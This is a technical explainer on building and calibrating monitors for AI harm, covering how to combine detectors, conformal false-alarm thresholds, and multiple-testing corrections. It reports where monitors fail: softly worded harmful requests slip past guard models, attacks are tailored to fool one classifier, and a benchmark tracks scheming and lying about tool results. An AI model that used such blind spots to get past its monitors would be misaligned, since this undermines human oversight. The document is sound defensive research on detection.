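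Taking the maximum score is therefore better when detectors specialize in different harms and each harmful interaction sets off only one of them. This requires scores on a common scale or a separate threshold for each detector. Summing the scores is better when several detectors each pick up part of the same evidence. In this example, the sum performs better overall once more than about a third of harmful interactions affect both detectors.

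With more detectors, choosing the wrong rule leads to more missed harm. If ten such detectors share the 1% and only one of them responds to the harm, the any-detector rule catches 15% and the sum catches less than 5%. If all ten respond, the any-detector rule catches 77% and the sum catches more than 99.9%. A provider that expects both kinds of harm can split the 1% between the rules. With two detectors, allowing 0.5% for the sum and 0.25% for each separate score would catch at least 60% of the harm that both respond to and at least 21% of the harm that only one responds to.

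The 69% also depends on the detectors being independent. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8 on both harmful and harmless interactions, the sum catches only 41%, barely more than one detector alone. Running five nearly identical classifiers adds little, however the provider combines them.

### Seven monitors at the same false-alarm rate

Karne ran the fair test on real detectors, using the same four text classifiers, two activation probes and Latent Guard whose false alarms on 10,000 harmless prompts were described earlier. The harmful prompts were 647 requests from three public test sets, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt wording. Karne gave every version to Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer.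 A monitor matters most for these requests, because the model doesn't stop them itself.

With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 harmful requests. Pairing it with WildGuard under the any-detector rule cut this to 108, but the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. When gpt-oss-safeguard alone was set to flag the same share of harmless prompts, it missed 116, only eight more than the pair. Most of the 45-request reduction therefore came from allowing more false alarms.

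At a total of 1%, even that small advantage disappeared.

| Arrangement | Harmless prompts flagged | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 1.0% | 153 |
| WildGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard, each at its own 1% threshold | 1.8% | 108 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone, looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| WildGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard, stricter thresholds | 1.0% | 163 |
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, average rank | 1.0% | 133 |
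| Any of the seven monitors | 1.0% | 184 |

None of the 21 pairs beat the best single monitor under the any-detector rule, and using all seven monitors was worse than using the best pair. The best pair missed 163 requests and the best single monitor missed 153, a difference too small to show that pairing does harm. The pair's 95% interval runs from 145 to 180, and gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts vary so much between runs that another of Karne's tables lists 162 misses for it. The experiment does rule out a large benefit from this rule on these requests.

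Overlapping misses explain only a small part of the result. Fifteen of the 21 pairs had more shared misses than independence would predict, but at most 23 more. If the best pair's misses had been independent, it would still have missed 149 requests, almost as many as the single monitor's 153. The stricter thresholds explain most of the result. Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.5% raised WildGuard's misses from 177 to 221 and gpt-oss-safeguard's from 162 to 238.

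For independent detectors, the any-detector rule reduces misses only if the product of their miss rates at the stricter thresholds is below the miss rate of the best detector with the whole budget. In the bell-curve example, the pair's miss rate is 0.72 × 0.72, or 0.51, which is lower than the single detector's 0.63. For WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard at 0.5% each, the product is 0.64 × 0.69, or 0.44, which is no better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. A detector that loses recall quickly as its threshold rises is a poor choice for sharing a budget.

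Karne allowed each monitor in a pair the same individual false-positive rate. A provider could instead give most or all of the false-positive budget to the stronger monitor. Because giving it everything is one option, the best division can't do worse than the stronger monitor alone, at least on the data used to choose the division. An equal division didn't help in Karne's test, but an unequal one might.

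### Why averaging ranks helped only one pair

Karne also tested averaging the two monitors' results, which is closer to a sum. To put all monitors on one scale, Karne converted each score to a rank among the 10,000 harmless prompts. The pair flagged a request if the average of its two ranks was high enough. This caught more than the any-detector rule for 13 of the 21 pairs, but only WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, which had 133 misses, also beat the best single monitor.

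Converting scores to ranks discards how far a score lies above the harmless ones, which matters most at low false-positive rates. A score just above those of 99% of harmless prompts gets a rank of 0.99 and a score far above all of them gets 1.00, although the second may be much stronger evidence. With two independent detectors and a 1% false-positive budget, the average rank must reach about 0.93 to raise an alarm. A request with the highest possible rank on one detector then needs a rank of about 0.86 on the other, so neither detector can raise an alarm by itself. In the two-detector example, averaging ranks would catch 63% of the harm that both detectors respond to but 9% of the harm that only one responds to.

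This explains why Llama Guard 3 combined so poorly with other monitors. By itself it missed 321 of the 344 requests, and averaging its ranks with another monitor's gave worse results than the any-detector rule in all six pairs that included it. The pair of Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 305 requests, twice as many as gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

A much weaker detector can still improve recall, but only if its score gets a small weight. Suppose that in the bell-curve example, the second detector's score shifts by only 0.5 on harmful interactions, while the first's still shifts by 2. Adding the scores with equal weights gives a recall of 29%, worse than the 37% from the first detector alone. Weighting them in proportion to their shifts, four to one, as the lemma prescribes, raises recall to 40%.

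### Two weighted sums that improved recall

Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the logits from a probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations and an external classifier, a separate language model trained to recognize harmful exchanges. They set every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so this comparison also used a matched rate. They evaluated the systems on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

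The probe and the external classifier together caught substantially more than either did alone. Combining two external classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair takes more compute to run. This seems to be because the two external classifiers overlap more, since their scores had a higher rank correlation with each other than the probe's scores had with the external classifier's. The probe was trained on the same exchanges as the external classifiers, so using a different representation of the input was enough to make its errors different.

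The team chose the weights on the same data that it used for testing, which normally makes a combination look better than it is. Here the bias is probably small, since equal weights did almost as well. The production system gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, though it uses the classifier only when the probe's score is high enough.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested combinations of detectors on kinds of harm absent from their training data. They trained a safety classifier on a restricted set of conversations and measured its recall on seven other kinds of failure, including scheming, extreme flattery and lying about the results of function calls. They set all thresholds to allow 1% false positives on ordinary safe conversations. The classifier's average recall was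 38.8%. Using the highest score from five similar classifiers gave a slightly lower recall, 37.1%, because the five scores were highly correlated.

The combination that helped was a weighted sum of the classifier's score and the scores of two anomaly detectors, which measure how unusual a conversation is without assessing harm. One anomaly detector uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text. The other uses Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the classifier's activations are from those for safe training conversations. The combination raised average recall to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from attempts to get around a model's safety training (from 46% to 70%) and from scheming (from 37% to 51%). Recall on insecure code stayed below 1%.

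The anomaly score, a Mahalanobis distance, typically ran from 50 to 100, while the classifier's logits were far smaller, so a plain sum or maximum would have depended almost entirely on the anomaly score. Feng and colleagues instead multiplied the anomaly score by a weight, choosing the largest one that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm at a 1% false-positive rate. This procedure needs no examples of the unfamiliar harm, which a provider wouldn't have.

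The matched false-positive rate applied only to ordinary safe conversations. When the team translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which the training data did not cover, the combined system flagged 97.8% of them, while the classifier alone flagged none. If 1% of a provider's harmless traffic were like this, the combined system's total false-positive rate would almost double, from 1% to about 2%. For a fair comparison, the classifier alone would then need a looser threshold. The fault was easy to reduce once known. After 20 harmless Swahili conversations were added to the reference data for the Mahalanobis distance, a combination of that distance and the classifier flagged 7.6% of the Swahili conversations instead of 98.4%, and its recall on harm stayed at 44.8%.

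Cunningham and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem. Their probe had the same refusal rate on WildChat as the external classifiers, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### Attacks aimed at one detector

A second detector is most useful when an attacker has prepared an input to fool the first one. Leong's 49 attack prompts were of this kind. The best single backup classifier caught 46 of them (93.9%), and the best two together caught 48. The 95% interval for 48 out of 49 is 89.3% to 99.6%, which includes the single backup's rate.

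The choice of inputs favours the backups, because the set was built so that the first classifier misses every harmful input. A provider therefore can't treat 48 out of 49 as the recall of the whole system. Leong also tested two general-purpose language models on 50 harmful prompts that weren't tailored to either model. The alarm, which depended on the two models disagreeing, went off for only one prompt, because both models had already scored most of the prompts as harmful. It would also fail to go off if both models wrongly scored a request as safe.

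The experiment still gives good reason to expect a second detector to help against this type of attack. In a related set of 22 attacks, Leong found that the first classifier's scores for most were indistinguishable from its scores for harmless text. Lowering its threshold enough to catch those attacks would also have flagged much of the harmless traffic. A second detector can catch such attacks with far fewer false alarms. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, prompted to rate how dangerous an input was, flagged 41 of the 49 attacks and only 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. Under the any-detector rule, it would add at most about 0.7 percentage points to the total false-positive rate on such prompts.

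### What could explain the different results

The experiments combined scores differently. Cunningham and colleagues averaged logits, which keep the difference between strong and overwhelming evidence, while Karne averaged ranks, which lose it. Cunningham and colleagues also had better-matched detectors. Their probe was almost as good as their external classifier, so equal weights suited the pair. In Karne's set, the linear probe missed 270 requests and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153. Averaging their ranks gave 181 misses, which is worse than using gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The only pair in that set that beat the best single detector combined the two strongest detectors. Nobody has published Karne's comparison with weighted logits, so some of the disagreement may come only from how the scores were combined.

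Training data probably matter more than how the detectors are weighted. Cunningham and colleagues trained and tested the probe and the classifier on examples from one narrow field. Karne's seven monitors were general-purpose, and all of them treated blunt wording as a sign of harm. No weighting can recover evidence that none of the detectors measures. When Karne retrained one of the classifiers, Qwen3Guard, on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings and reset its threshold to 1%, the share it missed fell from 78% to 6% on 88 requests kept out of training. The best of the 21 pairs of monitors missed 39% of the full set. However, the retrained classifier flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts that contain violent-sounding words, up from 0.4%. The test requests also came from the same sources as the training requests, so the miss rate on real traffic is probably higher than 6%.

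The type of harmful input also affects how many detectors respond to it. An attack tailored to one classifier leaves others largely unaffected, as in Leong's test, and the any-detector rule suits that case. Detailed exchanges about weapons seem to have raised the scores of both of Anthropic's detectors somewhat, which favours summing the scores. Many of the softly worded requests barely raised the score of any of Karne's monitors, and using a better detector helped far more than adding another one. A provider can find out which case it faces by taking the harmful examples its best detector misses and checking whether the candidate detector gives them scores that are rare among harmless interactions.

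## How can a raw score be given a known false-alarm rate?

Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate requires setting each detector's threshold to produce that rate, because developers' default thresholds produce different rates. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, ran four guard models (classifiers that screen a language model's inputs or outputs) on identical items through their standard interfaces. On average, ShieldGemma 9B flagged 3.8% of harmless items, Llama Guard 3 4.8%, WildGuard 13.1% and Aegis 18.7%. A provider that replaced ShieldGemma with Aegis could get about five times as many false alarms.

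Split conformal calibration finds a threshold with a known false-positive rate for any detector. It requires only harmless examples, which a provider has plenty of, and it works however the scores are distributed.

### Ranking a score among harmless ones

The provider first freezes the detector, including its prompt and any smoothing of its scores. It then takes a benign reference set, n harmless interactions that played no part in training, and scores each of them. When a new interaction arrives with score s, the provider computes

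p = (1 + number of reference scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

and flags the interaction if p is at or below the target rate α. Suppose the reference set has 2,000 interactions and 12 of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 13/2,001, or 0.65%, and the provider flags the interaction at a 1% target.

The rule amounts to a fixed threshold, so nobody has to compute p for every interaction. With 2,000 reference scores and a 1% target, p is low enough exactly when at most 19 reference scores are at or above s, which means s exceeds the 20th highest reference score.

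Suppose the new interaction is also harmless and is exchangeable with the 2,000 reference interactions, meaning that shuffling all 2,001 would not change their joint distribution. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the ranking. The provider flags the interaction only if its score is in the top 20, which has a probability of 20/2,001, just under 1%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, derive this result from permutation tests, which compare data with shuffled versions of themselves. The result depends only on ranks, so it holds however good or bad the detector is. Even a detector that scored interactions at random would flag about 1% of harmless traffic, though it would
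 flag only about 1% of harmful traffic too.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new interaction, and leaving it out makes the threshold too loose. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of a text classifier that guards AI agents, set a threshold that allowed at most three alerts on 192 legitimate replies (under 2%). A new reply triggers an alert if it ranks among the top four of 193, so the expected false-positive rate is 2.1% if the replies are exchangeable. The difference is small here, but a provider that allowed one alert on 100 legitimate replies would get an expected rate of about 2%, double the 1% it intended.

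The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a reference set can be too small to flag anything. A 1% target needs at least 99 harmless interactions, a 0.1% target needs 999, and a 0.001% target needs 99,999.

Ties make the method more conservative. The formula counts reference scores equal to s as if they were higher. This can only raise p, so the false-positive rate stays within the target but may fall far below it. Suppose a detector gives 3% of harmless interactions its maximum score of 1. Even an interaction that scores 1 then has a p of about 3%, so a provider with a 1% target never flags anything.

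A p of 0.65% means that harmless interactions rarely score this high. It is not the probability that the interaction is harmless. If 0.001% of interactions are harmful, at most about one in 650 interactions with a p of 0.65% or less would be harmful.

A provider can check the calibration on a second batch of harmless interactions. About 1% of them should have a p-value at or below 1%, about 10% should have a p-value at or below 10%, and so on. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) runs this check on simulated particle-physics data and finds p-values close to uniform, as expected. A clear excess of small values would mean the new batch differs from the reference set.

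### Calibrating several detectors as one

The rank argument works for any score, including one that combines several detectors. The provider freezes the detectors and the rule that combines them, such as a maximum or a weighted sum, and computes the combined score for every reference interaction. With 2,000 reference interactions and a 1% target, the threshold is again just above the 20th highest score, and the whole set of detectors has an expected false-positive rate of at most 1%. The provider doesn't need to know how much the detectors' errors overlap, because they overlap in the reference set just as they do in new traffic.

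Calibrating each detector separately gives no such guarantee, because their false alarms can add up. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) sets a 5% conformal threshold for each of three anomaly detectors and accepts a case only if it passes all three, so it could reject up to 15% of normal cases.

If the provider instead flags an interaction only when at least half of the detectors do, the combined false-alarm rate is at most twice the rate of each detector, however many detectors there are. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for prediction sets, and the same argument covers alarms. Suppose ten detectors each flag 1% of harmless interactions. Together they raise 10 false alarms per 100 harmless interactions. Each interaction that the provider flags accounts for at least five of those alarms, so the provider can flag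 at most two of the 100. Calibrating the combined rule directly is still better, because it gives a rate close to the target instead of an upper limit that may be far above the actual rate.

If the provider calibrates the maximum of the raw scores, a detector whose scores run much higher than the others' will still raise nearly all the alarms. The provider can fix this by using one reference set to convert each detector's score into a p-value, which puts all the detectors on one scale, and taking the smallest p-value as the combined score. It then uses a second reference set to find the threshold at which the detectors together flag 1% of harmless interactions. For ten detectors with independent errors, that threshold is about 0.1%, and it is higher if their errors overlap. A Bonferroni correction would set it at 0.1% regardless of overlap. The second set has to be separate because the conversion,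 like the detectors, must be frozen before the final calibration. Adding or retraining any detector changes the combined score, so the provider must then calibrate again.

### The rate a provider actually gets

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the reference sets the provider might have drawn, but the provider draws only one and may keep the resulting threshold for months. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a company in this position and note that it can learn little about its own system from a guarantee that holds on average across companies.

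The false-positive rate varies from one reference set to another with a known distribution. Each reference score has some share of harmless traffic above it. If the reference interactions are independent draws and there are no ties, these shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With the threshold at the 20th highest score, the realised false-positive rate is the 20th smallest of 2,000 such shares. It follows a Beta(20, 1981) distribution, which has a mean of 1.0% and lies between about 0.6% and 1.5% in 95% of cases. On 10 million harmless interactions a day, that range corresponds to 61,000 to 148,000 false flags. About 47% of reference sets produce a rate above 1%.

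In general, the realised false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. Its standard deviation is about 1/√(nα) times its mean, so its relative precision depends on nα, the number of reference interactions expected above the threshold. A target rate ten times lower therefore needs a reference set ten times larger for the same relative precision.

| Target rate | Harmless reference interactions | Realised rate in 95% of cases |
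|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.61% to 1.48% |
| 1% | 20,000 | 0.87% to 1.14% |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.01% to 0.28% |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 0.06% to 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 0.087% to 0.114% |

Redrawing reference sets from a fixed pool can understate this variation. Bista and colleagues drew sets of different sizes for an email classifier with a 1% false-positive target. The standard deviation of the false-positive rate was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails, 0.2 points with 1,000 and zero with 2,000. It was zero at 2,000 because the team had only 2,000 reference emails, so every draw of that size was the same set. For fresh sets of 2,000, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points.

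A provider that wants to be 95% sure that its own threshold's realised rate is at most 1% can set the threshold just above the 13th highest of 2,000 reference scores instead of the 20th. The average rate then falls to 0.65%, and the provider loses any recall the detector would have gained between 0.65% and 1%. A larger reference set reduces this loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that this stronger guarantee needs independent draws, whereas exchangeability is enough for a guarantee on the average rate. The difference matters if many reference interactions come from the same few customers or templates. For example, *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* drew its legitimate test replies from only 24 request templates, so it computed its uncertainty by resampling whole templates.

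General-purpose bounds can be much looser than the Beta distribution. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a threshold that flags at most a share q of m harmless reference cases has

false-positive rate ≤ q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

The added margin is the same at every threshold. With 2,000 reference cases and 95% confidence, it is three percentage points, so a threshold with a 1% target guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 4%. The Beta distribution gives a limit of 1.4% for the same data. A provider would need more than 1.8 million reference cases to reduce the margin to 0.1 points.

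The Beta calculation assumes that the provider fixes one target in advance. A provider that uses several cutoffs, say one for logging and a stricter one for blocking, needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values to provide such a bound. With 1,000 reference cases and 90% confidence, their adjustment raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8% and the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to about 0.46%. A 0.1% cutoff would then flag nothing, so very low targets need far larger reference sets under this guarantee.

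### When no harmless interaction sets off the alarm

A provider may test a threshold on n independent harmless interactions and see no false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once f exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. The provider can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

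After 3,000 harmless interactions without an alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms per 10 million harmless interactions. Showing that the rate is at most 0.001% takes about 300,000 harmless interactions without an alarm. The same limit applies if the provider sets the threshold just above the highest score among n harmless interactions. The actual false-alarm rate then follows a Beta(1, n) distribution, which has a mean of 1/(n + 1) and about a 5% chance of being 3/n or higher.

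This assumes that the reference interactions are harmless and represent harmless traffic. If some are harmful, they probably score near the top and push the threshold higher, which lowers recall. At a prevalence of 0.001%, a random sample of 2,000 interactions contains on average 0.02 harmful ones, so unlabelled traffic works well for a 1% false-alarm target, but not for a 0.001% target. For that target, a sample of a million would put the threshold at the tenth highest score, and the sample would contain about ten harmful interactions. If those took the top ten places, the detector would flag only interactions that scored above the lowest of them.

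The opposite error is to build the reference set from interactions that an earlier filter has already cleared. Such a set lacks many of the harmless interactions that look suspicious, so the threshold is too low and the false-positive rate too high. Bista and colleagues warn that confirmed-legitimate emails are biased in this way because they come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews and customers' confirmations. They recommend matching the mix of email types in the reference set to the mix in actual use.

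### Low overall, high for some

A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% across all harmless traffic can have a rate of 5% for a group that produces 2% of that traffic. This happens if the detector flags 5% of the group's harmless interactions and none of anyone else's, because 0.02 × 5% = 0.1%. In general, a group's rate can be as high as the overall rate divided by the group's share of harmless traffic.

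Real detectors show differences this large. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model with 0.8 billion parameters that flags 4.3% of safe English prompts. At the same operating point, it flags 16.2% of safe prompts in European and Semitic languages, 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indic languages. A version with 4 billion parameters still flags 60.7% of safe Indic prompts. If Indic prompts made up 1% of harmless traffic and the rest were in English, the smaller model's overall rate would be 4.9%, so someone monitoring only that rate would see little sign of the problem with Indic prompts.

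The provider can fix this by calibrating each group separately. It sorts the reference set by group, computes a threshold for each, and compares a new interaction only with reference interactions from the same group. The rank argument then applies within each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this Mondrian conformal prediction. The provider must define the groups in advance, using something it can observe when an interaction arrives, such as the language, the length or the product it came through.

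Every group then needs a full-sized reference set. If each of twenty languages needs 20,000 reference interactions to give the desired precision at a 0.1% target, the provider needs 400,000 in total. In a language with fewer than 999 reference interactions, the provider can never flag anything at that target, so harmless users are protected but all harmful interactions get through. Recall can also differ between languages even when their false-positive rates are equal. A detector that gives high scores to most harmless Hindi prompts needs a much higher threshold for Hindi, so it may miss many harmful ones.

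A provider would run out of reference data if it tried to protect every conceivable group this way. It could instead lower the overall false-positive rate. To keep the rate at or below 1% in every group that makes up at least 2% of harmless traffic, it would have to run the detector at an overall rate of 0.02%. For numerical predictions with continuous inputs, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better than this crude approach for all groups of a given size.

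### Three email filters at a 1% target

Bista and colleagues tested conformal calibration on three phishing detectors. They trained one, the small language model BERT, for the task and only prompted the other two, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. They calibrated each detector on 2,000 legitimate emails and tested it on 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails. For comparison, they tuned an ordinary threshold for each detector on separate validation data, again aiming for a 1% false-alarm rate.

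| Detector | Distinct scores | False positives, tuned → conformal | Recall, tuned → conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% → 0.6% | 99.6% → 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% → 0.8% | 93.8% → 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% → 0.1% | 88.7% → 56.4% |

Conformal calibration kept the false-positive rates of all three detectors within the target. Recall fell along with the false-positive rate for each detector, because calibration did not improve the detector's ability to tell phishing from ordinary email. An ordinary threshold at the same score would have given the same result, but the team would have needed to know which score to use.

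Claude's 4.0% is the overshoot described earlier, which the team attributes to Claude's eleven coarse scores. If many legitimate emails had the same score as the tuned threshold, much of the improvement came from counting ties correctly, which a provider could also do without p-values.

A detector with too few distinct scores can't be set to every false-positive rate, because its threshold can only move from one score to the next. No threshold for GPT-4o gave a false-positive rate between 0.1% and 1.5%, so its recall stayed at 56.4% for every target from 0.1% to 1% and was 88.7% at a target of 5%. Claude's recall fell from 87.5% at a 1% target to 72.9% at 0.5% and 4.0% at 0.1%, while BERT still caught 96.8% at 0.1%. A provider that needs a very low false-positive rate should count the distinct scores its detector produces near the top of the range before relying on it.

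The team tried two ways around the problem. One was to run GPT-4o with some randomness in its output and average the scores from three runs. This gave 105 distinct scores and a recall of 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, compared with 33 scores and 28.5% for a single random run. It also tripled the computation. The other was to break ties at random. If G reference scores lie above the new one, E are equal to it and U is a random number between 0 and 1, then

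p = (G + U(E + 1)) / (n + 1)

This uses the whole 1%, and it raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0% at a false-positive rate of 1.1%. But the verdict on 17.2% of emails depended on the random number, and two sets of random numbers gave different verdicts on 7.0% of them. A blocked email could therefore get through if the sender tried again.

At a phishing rate of 2%, conformal calibration reduced BERT's false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 10 to 43. But both the tuned and conformal thresholds met the 1% target. Using a different reference sample could easily change the false-alarm rate from 0.8% to 0.6%, so the tuned threshold might do better in a repeat with new samples.

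The guarantee weakened when the reference emails came from a different source. Bista and colleagues calibrated on legitimate emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and tested on legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, a public collection for testing spam filters. BERT's false-positive rate rose to 2.1%, or about 17 of 801 emails where the target allowed eight, while GPT-4o flagged none. When the two sources were swapped, GPT-4o's rate reached 1.7%. Claude stayed within the target both ways, at 0.6% and 0.8%. The team could not have predicted from the reference scores which of these combinations would fail.

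### Guard models on harmless paraphrases

Calibration can also show that a detector is of little use at an acceptable false-positive rate. Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested five guard models (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. At their default thresholds, the models rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases.

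The prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but they show how much the default thresholds differ on borderline requests. The p-values were also far from uniform for all five models.

Punjabi then calibrated a threshold for each prompt, assuming that harmless paraphrases of the same request are exchangeable. Calibration mainly brought the models' false-positive rates closer together, to between 11% and 23%. The lowest default rate was 5%, so calibration did not lower the rate for every model. Detection rates on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

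After calibration, four of the five models detected only 10% to 14% of the harmful requests. They flagged harmless paraphrases at about the same rate, so a random alarm would have done nearly as well. Only Llama Guard 4, which detected 42%, still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless paraphrases. Much of the high detection at default thresholds therefore came from flagging anything that looked dangerous. Far fewer interactions look dangerous in ordinary harmless traffic, so a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate on that traffic would be lower, and the same models would probably catch more.

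### One threshold for a reply in progress

Conformal calibration also works for a detector that checks a reply repeatedly while the model is writing it, if the provider treats the whole reply as one case. The provider runs the detector on each harmless reference reply, records the highest score across all the checks, and sets the threshold from those maxima. The false-positive rate then applies to complete replies, however many checks each one involves.

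Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested this approach with two ways of choosing the threshold. The first guarantees the false-alarm rate on average over reference sets. For a target ε, it picks the most sensitive threshold at which

(number of reference replies that raise an alarm + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

which is the conformal rule in another form. The second computes an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate at each threshold and picks the most sensitive one whose bound is still below the target. This guarantees the rate for all but a small, chosen share of reference sets. As expected, the first method caught more failures, because the second has to leave a safety margin.

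The team compared both with sequential tests, which accumulate evidence as the reply unfolds. At each step, such a test estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a bad reply than in a good one, and it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/ε. If the ratio is exact, a good reply of any length triggers an alarm with probability at most ε. In practice, a separate model for each step estimates the ratio from data. A second version sets the alarm level from additional good replies instead of using 1/ε.

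In the first experiment, the detectors had to spot wrong solutions that Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral-7B gave to mathematics problems. Both single-threshold methods kept their false-alarm guarantees. The sequential test with the 1/ε limit exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, presumably because its estimated ratios were inaccurate. The sequential tests caught more wrong solutions, but much later than the single thresholds, which raised the alarm about halfway through. A provider that wants to stop a dangerous reply before the user has read most of it may prefer the single thresholds, even if they miss a few more cases.

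The results for harmful conversations depended more on the detector than on the statistical method. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, a model trained to judge unfinished replies caught almost all the harmful ones, and the single thresholds did best. On conversations in which testers had tried to provoke harmful answers, Llama Guard supplied the scores. One of the sequential tests did best on these, but no method caught more than 80%. Another comparison replaced a dedicated checker of mathematical steps with the writing model's confidence in its own words, which takes no extra computation. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%.

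These experiments used false-alarm targets from 5% to 50%, so they don't show which method would work best at 0.1%. A single threshold for all replies may also produce most of its false alarms on the longest ones. Separate thresholds for different lengths would help, but only if the provider knows roughly how long a reply will be before the model finishes it.

Schirmer and colleagues also adapted the method to limit misses instead of false alarms. The provider scores n₀ harmful replies and picks the least sensitive threshold at which the number of misses plus one, divided by n₀ + 1, is at most the target. With 99 harmful examples and a 10% target, it can allow nine misses. In their mathematics experiment, this kept the miss rate at the chosen level, but false alarms were high when the permitted miss rate was low. One threshold can guarantee either the false-alarm rate or the miss rate, and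 the detector's quality determines the other. The guarantee on misses is also harder to rely on, because it requires new harmful replies to be exchangeable with the ones the provider scored, and attackers change what they do.

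## What does a Bonferroni correction guarantee, and what does it cost?

Conformal calibration can give each detector a known false-positive rate, but a provider that lets any of ten detectors raise the alarm also needs to limit their combined false-positive rate, F. For ten detectors screening one harmless interaction, F is the same as the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false alarm in a specified group of tests (the family). A Bonferroni correction keeps this probability within a chosen limit α by allowing each of the K detectors a false-positive rate of at most α/K.

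The proof takes one line:

P(at least one false alarm) ≤ P(detector 1 flags) + … + P(detector K flags) ≤ K × α/K = α

The first step is the union bound, which also gave the upper limit on F earlier. It holds no matter how the detectors' errors depend on one another, so the provider doesn't need to know how much the errors overlap. With conformal thresholds, the limit holds on average over reference sets, as it does for a single detector.

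The Šidák correction is slightly looser, allowing each detector a rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K). If the detectors err independently, their chances of passing a harmless interaction multiply to 1 − α, so the family-wise error rate is exactly α. For ten detectors and a 1% budget, each gets 0.1005% instead of 0.1%. If no two detectors flagged the same harmless interaction, the total would be 1.0045%, just over budget. The gain is so small that it is hardly worth assuming independence. Leong built a Šidák correction into software that uses two detectors to monitor traffic for changes, but has not shown that the detectors' errors meet the condition the correction needs.

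### Which detector fired?

Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), and so on, up to α for the last. It stops at the first p-value above its limit and counts only the detectors before that point as having fired.

Holm's method also needs no assumption about dependence between the detectors. Suppose that m of the K detectors screen for something that is absent from an interaction. Before Holm's method accepts its first false alarm, it can have accepted at most K − m true ones, so the limit it has reached is at most α/m. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the m detectors' p-values to be at or below α/m, and by the union bound the chance of that is at most α.

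Holm's method flags the same interactions as Bonferroni's, because it flags one only if the smallest p-value is at or below α/K. It helps when the provider wants to know which detectors fired, for example to choose between a cybersecurity reviewer and a biologist. Suppose ten detectors share a 1% budget, the cyberattack detector has a p-value of 0.04%, and the biology detector has one of 0.105%. Bonferroni's limit is 0.1% for both, so only the cyberattack detector counts. Holm's method raises the limit for the second-smallest p-value to 0.111%, so both detectors count and both reviewers see the case.

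Holm's method probably seldom has much advantage over Bonferroni in screening AI interactions. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, compared corrections in a simulation and on 1,296 product experiments at Spotify. Holm's method had almost no advantage when few of the measured quantities had really changed. Similarly, most harmful interactions probably involve one kind of harm, which only a few of the detectors would pick up.

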